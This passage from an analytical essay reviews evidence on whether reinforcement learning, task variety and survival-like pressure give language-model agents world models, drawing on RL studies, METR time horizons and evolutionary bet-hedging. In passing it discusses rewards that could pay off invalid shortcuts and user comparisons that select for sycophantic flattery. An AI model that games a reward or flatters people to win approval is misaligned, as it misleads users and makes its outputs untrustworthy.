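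This is the best direct evidence that variety produces breadth, but these "environments" are puzzles that each call for a single answer. Nothing in them changes when the model acts, so a model can get better at all 400 without learning the effect of any action. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents need practice in worlds with different rules, and that neither more attempts nor more tasks in one world can replace it. The theorem on changing conditions would lead us to expect something close to this. The claim is still only an argument, though, and the grid world suggests that adding a world can also do harm.

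### Better odds or new abilities

Small gains in new environments would make sense if reinforcement learning only made a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model's chance on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

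$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The models trained by reinforcement learning beat the pretrained models they came from when each had one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

Some of those successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the model's reasoning. They checked the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the pretrained model ever got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass every test by guessing. They concluded that the training made good solutions more likely but created none that the pretrained model couldn't already produce.

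Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves seven of them 60% of the time and never solves the other three. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 5% to 42%. But with 24 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solves slightly more problems on average than the trained one, and with 128 it solves practically all ten, while the trained model still solves only seven.

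Suppose a perfect agent would always achieve these goals. The theorems don't depend on where an ability came from, so making an existing solution more likely counts as much as adding a new one. The failure rate δ drops from 0.95 to 0.4 on the seven goals and rises from 0.95 to 1 on the other three. Training therefore greatly improves the model's average but removes the weak guarantee that the pretrained model had across every goal. For the theorems, whether reinforcement learning removes abilities matters more than whether it adds them.

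Later studies confirm that reinforcement learning can lower a model's success rate over many attempts. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses occur on problems that the pretrained model solves only occasionally, not on easy ones.

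*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that such losses are sometimes unavoidable. It assumes that a model uses one mix of strategies for all problems. Once the strategies have specialised, any update that raises the average success rate on a single attempt must lower the success rate on some problem. For example, if algebra suits nine problems in ten and trial and error suits the tenth, training that makes algebra more likely on all of them raises the average but lowers the success rate on the tenth. The theorem does not cover a model that learns to recognise the tenth problem and changes its strategy, which would escape the trade-off.

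### Training for longer and on harder problems

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training or work over many turns might give a different result. Several groups have since tried both.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. However, a model can raise ordinary benchmark scores like these without solving anything that its predecessor couldn't solve in many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the original version of a small model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that the model got right only after training. But in a separate run, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the grading ignored the format of the answer,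 so longer training did add a little reasoning ability.

Language models are pretrained on so much text that nobody can be sure a solution is new to them. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on a made-up system for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might let it replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The network had to reduce a long string to a single target letter. For the harder strings, applying one rule at a time took more tokens than it was allowed.

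Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for instance by turning "bae" straight into "a", which the pretraining examples never did. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so the network could have been rewarded for invalid shortcuts, but most of the shortcuts it settled on were valid.

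Retraining only on successful attempts, the method that helped the router model, produced faster gains at first, but then the gains stopped. This method reinforces any bad steps that a successful attempt contains, while reinforcement learning discourages steps that are more common in failures. A 4-billion-parameter language model showed the same general pattern when it learned to simplify logic circuits. It could also use its new shortcuts on a type of circuit that had never required them in training.

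A second controlled study explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt but not within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems it raised both rates, provided the model trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally. Researchers who test on familiar mathematics will therefore see only more reliable success, while new abilities will appear if they train a model on problems slightly harder than it can reliably solve.

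Zhang and colleagues also varied the setting of the problems, for example by moving the same arithmetic from a zoo to a school. Half of the reinforcement-learning problems used the second setting, but the models failed to learn it if simple examples of it made up 0.1% or less of pretraining. With 1%, they mastered even the longest problems. This supports the view that pretraining supplies rough ability that reinforcement learning then makes reliable, but a model may not learn a setting that is almost absent from its pretraining text, however much it practises there. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes such limits to the lack of any learning signal when every attempt fails, and addresses them by starting with easier problems.

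The evidence that reinforcement learning gives tool-using agents new abilities is weaker than *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Out of 100 of these, the trained model solved five that the original had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved.

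Zhai and colleagues call this a substantial expansion specific to chained searches, but questions with two independent searches showed exactly the same gain and loss. Also, 64 failures don't prove that a problem is out of reach, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail 64 times in a row in about a quarter of cases. Their comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert records of the same 200 training questions solved only 73 of the chained questions, compared with 77 before training and 81 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made no overall difference on mathematics, which was not in the training.

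### When the environment is unfamiliar

In games whose states look nothing like ordinary text, reinforcement learning can make an agent more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed within several. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained small models on Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and on FrozenLake, another game on a small grid. Both games present the board as rows of symbols. In Sokoban, training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success on one attempt from 16% to 26% but cut its success within eight attempts from 47% to 34%. In ALFWorld and an online shopping environment, which describe their states in plain English, both success rates rose.

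The researchers thought the agent was settling on one way of playing before it understood the game, so they taught it the game first. The model played on its own and wrote down, before each move, what the board looked like and what it would look like next. They replaced these descriptions with the true ones, trained the model on the corrected records, and only then began reinforcement learning. They also added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the board. The table gives the resulting success rates on one attempt:

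| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 17% |
| Reinforcement learning | 26% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning with coordinates | 53% | 28% |
| Learning to predict, then reinforcement learning with coordinates | 60% | 71% |

In Sokoban, most of the improvement came from making the board readable, while in FrozenLake it came from learning to predict. When the researchers left the model's own mistaken descriptions in the records, it succeeded at Sokoban only 39% of the time, so the correct content seems to have mattered. However, these are single runs, and what the model learned didn't carry over. A model trained on Sokoban this way succeeded at FrozenLake 16% of the time, slightly less often than an untrained one. On a larger Sokoban board with two boxes, it succeeded 0.9% of the time, which is more than the comparison model's 0.1% but too low to count as competence.

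### Does learning to predict help an agent act?

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025) taught models to predict the state of a Rubik's cube. This training let a probe read the cube's state more accurately from a model's internal activity. Models with more accurate probes gained more from later reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) extends the idea to household tasks and customer service. The model predicts what it will observe after an action and earns a reward if the prediction is close in meaning to the actual observation. In ALFWorld, the household benchmark, this training alone raised the success rate from 13% to 33%, though the model never received a reward for completing a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards task completion, reached 81%, and combining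 the two reached 88%. In customer service, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 38% and the combination reached 44%. Training the model to reproduce the exact wording of each observation brought no benefit in ALFWorld.

It is tempting to conclude that the agent acted better because it understood its environment better. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, checked by giving it false information. They repeated the prediction training in ALFWorld but scored each prediction against a real observation from some other moment. In another version they ignored the prediction and tossed a coin for the reward. Here is how the models did when they had a list of the allowed actions:

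| Reward for | Predictions correct | Success on one attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| Matching the true observation | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Matching a wrong observation | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Nothing (coin toss) | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The model trained on wrong observations became much worse at predicting but still kept about nine-tenths of the gain. Even the coin-toss model kept nearly three-quarters. Without the list of allowed actions, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three. All three spent far less time stuck in loops than the untrained model, attempted fewer actions that the environment couldn't carry out, and weighed alternatives more often. These habits help in almost any environment, and a model can acquire them without learning anything about this one.

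The audit by Che and colleagues seriously weakens the case for treating a rise in success as evidence of a better world model, but it doesn't contradict the theorems. An agent that succeeds a third of the time at six kinds of household task is far less competent than the theorems assume. The theorems also concern a model recovered from an agent's choices, whereas the audit tested predictions in words, and an agent can act on knowledge that it describes badly.

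The audit also doesn't entirely refute the earlier studies. Its main experiments stop before the agent gets any reward for completing tasks, and the work on Rubik's cubes and household tasks found a benefit in that later stage. Familiarity may also explain why correct content mattered in Sokoban but hardly mattered in the audit. Without further training, the model already predicted nearly half of what happened in ALFWorld's kitchens, presumably because its pretraining text described kitchens, but it could barely interpret a Sokoban board. If so, learning to predict should help most in environments that text doesn't cover, though nobody has yet run the audit's controls in one.

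The timing of such training may matter too. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that an agent that first learned to write forecasts in post-training picked up the format, but its forecasts were plausible-looking and often wrong. They had to start teaching forecasting earlier, with a large set of agent records that included summaries of what happened next.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, question whether software agents should predict what they will observe after an action. For example, an agent can run a search more easily than it can guess the results. They instead trained a model to judge whether a proposed action will advance the task and to replace it if not, which improved average scores by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative. Acting first and seeing the result works for a search, but an agent has to know the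 result beforehand if it can't undo the action, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

### Games and goals that nobody prepared the model for

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is a much more impressive case of transfer than anything in these experiments, if the games were really new to it. The model's size, the breadth of its training and practice on similar games could each explain the score, and we can't tell which did from the score alone.

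In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measure how fully a model uses its abilities when given a goal, which success rates also don't show. They test the model on each part of a task separately, calculate how well it should do on the whole task, and compare that with how well it does. For example, a model that gets each of three steps right 90% of the time should complete all three about 73% of the time. If it completes all three only 50% of the time, it isn't fully using its abilities.

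Most of the models tested fell short in this way, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. Those models are now old, but the method is still useful here because, unlike the theorems, it can distinguish an agent that doesn't know how its environment works from one that knows but doesn't use that knowledge. It doesn't measure regret, because it compares a model's performance with the best that model could do, not the best achievable. A model with very little ability can therefore count as perfectly goal-directed.

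### Why a 27-hour task is not a goal of known depth

The broadest measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The figure now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

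The 27 hours do not measure goal depth n, and the 50% success rate does not correspond to a failure rate δ of 0.5. Hours measure how long a person needs, and a person may need a day to find one faulty line in a large program. If the checker only runs the tests at the end, that is a single sub-goal, for which the theorem gives no limit on the error. The same 27-hour time horizon could also consist of 324 five-minute sub-goals that all had to succeed in order. Competence at every goal of that depth, with δ at most 0.5, would limit the error to about 0.06 for a transition that happens half the time.

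δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best achievable result. A model that completes 50% of the tasks has an average shortfall of a half if every task is possible, but only a sixth if no agent could complete more than 60%. δ could still be well above the average on some tasks, reaching 1 on any that the model never completes.

METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, and success at many separate projects isn't the same as success at many goals in one environment. At the current rate, the horizon would be ten times as long in a year, but it would be no closer to measuring n and δ. It does show that models can keep a long piece of work on course, which rules out any simple account in which small errors soon ruin the work. Measuring n and δ for the theorem would require setting many different multi-step goals in one of these environments and working out how well the best possible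 agent would do.

That last step is hard for software and may be impossible for much other work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This is compatible with METR's finding that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. If success rose from 50% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 30% to 45% on the others, both would have improved while the gap grew from 20 percentage points to 45.

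The transfer experiments would lead us to expect a large gap like this, because reinforcement learning needs a score and most of its benefit stays close to what the model practised. The gap also falls at the limit of what the theorems can describe. Nobody can say what the best achievable chance of success is for "find a research question worth asking", so an agent's regret on that goal has no definite value.

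## Whether a broad range of tasks can replace survival pressure

Evolution produced capable animals without anyone choosing tasks or scoring the results. An animal that failed badly enough died, and its line ended if it had no offspring. On the survival view, AI training lacks this pressure, and more training tasks won't make up for it.

Karpathy's *The space of minds* (November 2025) contrasts the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Animals must keep a body alive in a dangerous physical world, among rivals and predators that are also adapting. They face many kinds of task, and "failing at any task means death", so they are under pressure to be good at everything. A language model mostly learns to imitate human text. Developers then train it on particular problems and choose between versions with A/B tests, in which the company gives different users different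 versions and counts how many return. Karpathy calls this "commercial evolution" and thinks it leaves a model's abilities uneven, because no single failure is fatal.

His example of an uneven ability is counting the r's in "strawberry", which many language models got wrong. This is weak evidence that broad competence requires the threat of death, because other animals face that threat and can't count letters either, and humans didn't evolve to spell. Animals are good at what their ancestors' survival depended on and often very bad at everything else. There are better arguments for the survival view, such as that a living thing has to maintain itself.

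### Having something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that researchers who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals don't ask whose goals they are. Man and Damasio think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have the overriding goal of preserving itself. Organisms pursue that goal through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range that supports life. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot doesn't need to look after itself if people keep its wires connected and its temperature suitable.

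Active inference, a theory of perception and action, connects self-maintenance to world models. According to *Active inference goes to school*, anything that stays separate from its surroundings over time must remain within a limited range of states for most of it. A human body, for example, has to stay at about 37°C. The brain predicts how its sensations will change and acts to keep the body within that range. An animal that waits until it is freezing to look for shelter may not reach it, so it has to anticipate the cold.

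However, a stone also stays in a narrow range of states without anticipating anything. *Every body's gotta eat* makes a related objection, that the theory fails to distinguish living things from everything else that persists. The good regulator theorem had a similar weakness, because a valve that never moved could satisfy it.

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning*, give a more specific reason to expect better models in living things. An organism's model has to predict and control how its actions will change its sensations, so the organism tests the model every time it acts. They argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding and that "passive" generative AI lacks it. The objection applies to a network that has only been pretrained. But an agent that edits code during reinforcement learning and then sees the tests fail is also testing its expectations by acting,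 and the argument doesn't require that wrong expectations threaten the agent's survival.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a network whose inputs could affect its ability to learn. The network classified images of handwritten digits. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, the network accepted or rejected the current digit's effect by trying both learning rates on the images it had just seen and keeping the one that gave more correct answers.

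The researchers then kept swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every 0 might be relabeled as a 9. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one. With a swap every 100 images, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the vulnerable one kept improving.

This shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when labels keep changing, but a network doesn't have to be vulnerable to adjust its rate. A designer could let any network try a higher and a lower rate on recent images and keep the better one. Man and colleagues compared their network only with ones whose rate was fixed or drifted randomly, so we can't tell whether the risk of harm contributed anything. Their network also relearned the labels after each swap, whereas the theorem on changing conditions allows no retraining.

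Some would say that such a network only simulates self-maintenance. *The Problem of Meaning* considers the objection that an agent would need a material body to have a real stake in anything. This may matter for whether the agent understands or cares, but it doesn't affect the theorems, which are only about how often an agent succeeds.

### What a rare failure costs

The survival view's other main argument is that when every failure is fatal, a small difference in average score becomes a large difference in survival. A system that passes 99% of its challenges has a 37% chance of getting through 100 in a row (0.99 to the hundredth power). For a system that passes 98%, the chance is 13%. The first system's average is only one point higher, but it is nearly three times as likely to survive.

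This makes reliability more valuable, but it doesn't always change which agent does better. Suppose two agents face 100 kinds of challenge. The even agent passes each kind 99% of the time. The uneven agent always passes 99 kinds and always fails the other one.

| Measure | Even agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of surviving 100 challenges of randomly chosen kinds | 37% | 37% |
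| Chance of surviving one challenge of every kind | 37% | 0% |

When the kinds of task come up at random, the agent with the higher average success rate always has the higher chance of survival too, so survival rewards the same behaviour as the average does, only more steeply. The two measures differ when an agent has to face every kind, because an agent that always fails at one kind out of 100 won't survive, however well it does at the other 99.

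If $p_i$ is the chance of passing kind $i$, the chance $S$ of surviving one challenge of every kind satisfies

$$\log S = \sum_i \log p_i .$$

Suppose an agent must pass every kind of task to survive, and it passes one kind 10% of the time and each of the others 99% of the time. Improving the weak kind by one percentage point makes survival 10% more likely, while the same improvement in a strong kind makes it about 1% more likely. Both improvements would raise an average score equally, so training on the average doesn't especially favor improving the weak kind.

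In nature, the difference also depends on whether a danger strikes one animal or all of them. Bergstrom and Lachmann give predation and drought as examples in *The fitness value of information*. Suppose predators catch 1% of a herd each month. Each animal has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 months, but the herd can replace its losses, and its growth depends on how its animals do on average. A drought hits the whole herd at once, so if no animal can survive one, the herd dies out no matter how well it does in other years. The survival view is right about shared dangers like drought, but overstated for dangers that strike individuals separately.

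### What evolution can teach a seed

Some desert plants live for a single season, and in many years there isn't enough rain for them to reproduce. If all of a plant's seeds germinated in the first spring, one drought could end its line, so some wait a year or more. Biologists call this bet-hedging. In a later paper also called *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) calculate how well such a line can do, and how much better it could do with advance signs of the weather.

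In one of their examples, an organism can develop into either of two forms, each suited to one kind of year. Suppose a wet-year plant leaves 7 offspring in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dry-year plant leaves 3.5 in a dry year and none in a wet one. If wet and dry years are equally common, a line that produces only wet-year plants has the highest average, at 3.5 offspring per plant, but it dies out in the first dry year. A line that produces half of each form averages only 2.6, but it survives every year and multiplies by about 2.5 a year in the long run.

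If plants of the wrong form leave no offspring, the best share of wet-year plants equals the probability of a wet year, however many offspring the right form leaves. An outsider could read that probability from the plants' mix of forms, much as the choice between the bell and the lamp revealed the robot's estimate. The plants have no brain, but lines with the wrong mix grew more slowly or died out, which left an accurate probability in the genes of the rest.

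A clue to the coming weather lets the line do better:

| What the plants have to go on | Best long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | × 2.47 |
| One clue that they all share, right 80% of the time | × 3.00 |
| A separate clue for each plant, each right 80% of the time | × 3.96 |
| A perfect clue | × 4.95 |

Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that a shared clue can multiply growth by at most $2^I$. Here $I$, the mutual information between the clue and the weather, is the number of bits by which the clue reduces uncertainty about the weather. A perfect clue to two equally likely kinds of year carries one bit, so it doubles growth. The clue that is right 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits and multiplies growth by 1.21.

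*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) shows that a population can exceed this limit if its members sense the environment separately. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) proves that, on average, a separately sensed signal is always worth more than its mutual information. In the example, 80% of the plants read the weather correctly every year, so they are never all wrong in the same year. Copies of one language model don't have this protection when they share a false belief. If one copy enters dates the wrong way round, the others probably do too.

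Plants that share a clue also have to avoid trusting it too much. If they all followed it every year, the first wrong forecast would kill them all. The best line puts 80% of its plants in the form that the clue favours and 20% in the other. Without a clue, the long-run growth rate is

$$g = \sum_e p(e)\log d_e + \sum_e p(e)\log x(e),$$

where $p(e)$ is how often each kind of year occurs, $d_e$ is the number of offspring that the right form leaves, and $x(e)$ is the share of plants in that form. Only the last sum depends on the mix, and it is the average pretraining loss with the sign reversed. A line that produces no dry-year plants dies out in a dry year. Similarly, a network that gives some word a probability of zero incurs an infinite loss if that word comes next.

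Pretraining therefore already penalizes rare failures as harshly as extinction does, but only failures of prediction. Reinforcement learning that scores a pass as 1 and a fail as 0 doesn't penalize failed actions this harshly, so Karpathy's contrast is a better criticism of reinforcement learning than of pretraining.

Mild failures put much less pressure on a line to be well informed. In another of the paper's examples, a plant with the wrong form for the year still leaves one offspring, while the right form leaves five in a wet year and three in a dry one. If more than five years in seven are wet, the best line produces only wet-year plants. Suppose 85% of years are wet, and a clue changes the forecast to either 80% or 90%. The line should produce only wet-year plants in both cases, so the clue doesn't help it. Animals also survive many of their failures, as when a fox misses one rabbit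 and chases another.

Accuracy also has diminishing returns in evolution. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* finds that more information always raises a population's fitness, but by less and less. For the plants with separate clues, the first 0.28 bits of information add 0.68 bits of growth, and the other 0.72 bits that a perfect clue would provide add only 0.32.

### Surviving without a world model

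Some bacterial colonies guard against antibiotics without sensing them. At any time, a few cells switch at random into a slow-growing state in which antibiotics rarely kill them. If an antibiotic arrives about once every 1,000 hours, in a simple model the best chance of switching into that state is about one in 1,000 per hour. The cells' behaviour is again tuned to something no cell has observed, in this case how often antibiotics arrive.

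Survival pressure can even favour organisms that can't use an informative clue. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues define the value of a clue as the largest loss of offspring worth accepting for the ability to use it. For the shared clue that is right 80% of the time, that loss is about 18% of a plant's offspring. If growing the necessary sensor reduces offspring by more than that, plants without one will take over. For bacteria, a sensor is less likely to provide a net benefit when the environment rarely changes.

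Neither the plants nor the bacteria have a world model in the sense used here, because such a model must include what each action does. A plant can't change the weather, so its mix of forms reflects how often it rains but not the effects of actions. A barnacle that closes its shell whenever a shadow passes over it doesn't need to know what cast the shadow, because the reflex works well enough.

A defender of the survival view can answer that these organisms lead simple lives, and that animals with more varied lives need more than reflexes. That is plausible, but it suggests that variety matters more than the threat of death. A response that works in one situation usually works in similar ones, so stored responses are enough for an agent whose situations are few or alike. They fail when a typical new situation is too different from all the ones they were made for.

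Suppose the right action depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, which makes about a million possible situations. An agent that can store only 10,000 responses could cover about 1% of them. If the effects of the facts combine in a simple way, the agent would do much better to learn those 20 effects and work out the right action from them. This gives an agent a reason to model its environment even if nothing can kill it. But a large language model can store a great many responses, so its training tasks may have to be extremely varied before memorizing responses stops working.

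Using the theorem on many goals to support the survival view also raises a formal difficulty. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but an agent that has died can't reach any other state. The theorem also requires success at many different goals, and staying alive is a single objective.

Richens and Everitt's theorem on changing conditions fits survival better because it keeps one objective and varies the environment. A line of animals that made nearly the best decisions after every local change would need an accurate causal model of whatever its survival depended on. But a line is tested only by the changes it meets. The dodo lived for thousands of years on an island without large predators and disappeared within a century of people settling there. Dangers a line never met are like the untested distinctions Nayebi describes, so a selection theorem can't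 show that the line was prepared for them.

Richens and colleagues mention death only once when discussing what their theorem implies for nature. They write that if an agent had to solve the either-or goals without repeated attempts, "perhaps due to risk of death", it would have to meet their limit on regret and therefore need a world model. They use this to argue that a wide range of human-like abilities could have arisen from simple goals, without special causes such as scarce food or a complicated social life.

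In that argument, death is just one reason an agent might have to get something right the first time. A traveller who asks an agent to book a flight also wants that. Reinforcement learning rewards first-try success too. The model may try the same task 16 times, but each attempt starts afresh, so the average score measures how often a single attempt succeeds. The theorem applies to any competent agent, however it became competent, so survival pressure can't be a requirement for having a world model. It could still be the only practical way to become competent enough, which is a question about training methods.

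### Penalties on rare failure in AI development

A developer could imitate survival pressure by rewarding a model only when it passes a long run of tasks that includes every kind. This would work badly at first, because a model that passes each task 90% of the time would get through a run of 100 about once in 38,000 attempts. In nearly every group of 16 attempts, all would fail, and the model would learn nothing. At 99% per task, 37% of runs would succeed, and the model could learn from how they differed from the failures. A survival-like score could therefore help make a reliable model more reliable, but it couldn't replace the ordinary training that made it reliable.

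Adversarial training comes closest to the way predators test an animal. A person or a program searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developers train the model on those inputs. Ordinary training reduces the average loss, while adversarial training tries to reduce the largest loss that an opponent can cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{x \in X} L(\theta, x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $X$ for the inputs the opponent can choose and $L$ for the loss. The booking agent that fails only when a payment times out scores 99% on ordinary tasks. But an opponent that found this weakness could set only tasks with a timeout, and the agent would score zero.

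This selects for competence on everything in $X$, which is close to the worst-case competence that the original theorems assume. But the opponent can find only failures that a checker recognises, and only by changing things within its control. For example, it can reword a traveller's request more easily than it can imitate everything an airline's computers might do. An opponent rewarded for making the model fail may also set impossible tasks. Measuring regret instead of loss would prevent that, but it requires knowing the best achievable result.

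Developers can also build tasks from past failures, as DeepSeek does with problems that its employees and partners report. Suppose an agent books the wrong day once in 10,000 bookings. A developer who tests it on 1,000 bookings has only about a 10% chance of seeing the error, but a million bookings by users would include about 100 cases. Recorded failures give AI development an advantage over evolution, because every later version of a model can learn from a single failure, whereas an animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it.

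The method selects against failures that somebody noticed, reported and turned into a task. A traveller may discover only at the airport that a booking has the wrong date, and blame themselves. People also stop asking for things that a model does badly, so its worst weaknesses may produce few reports. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable. To be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 10,000, someone would need to check about 30,000 bookings and find no failures.

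User comparisons are much less like survival. Suppose one version of an assistant is friendlier than another but makes a disastrous mistake on 1% of requests and loses all of those comparisons. If it wins 60% of the rest, it still wins 59% overall, because a vote about a disastrous mistake counts no more than a vote about tone. Many users will also vote before they discover the mistake. Comparisons like these select for what the average user likes at first sight. Karpathy expects the result to be sycophancy, where the model flatters people and agrees with them to win their approval.

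A company can end a line of models by withdrawing a weak one, and one notorious failure may be enough to make it do so. But it may also withdraw a model because it is expensive or unpopular, reasons unrelated to how the model handles rare events. The choice also conveys little information. Keeping the best of eight candidates supplies at most three bits, while a single training run adjusts billions of weights over many thousands of steps. Withdrawal can therefore select among world models that training has produced, but it can do little to produce one. Man and colleagues make a related point about older simulations in which a designer removed the least successful agents. The threat of removal didn't affect how those agents worked while they were running, so it didn't make them vulnerable in the way a living thing is.
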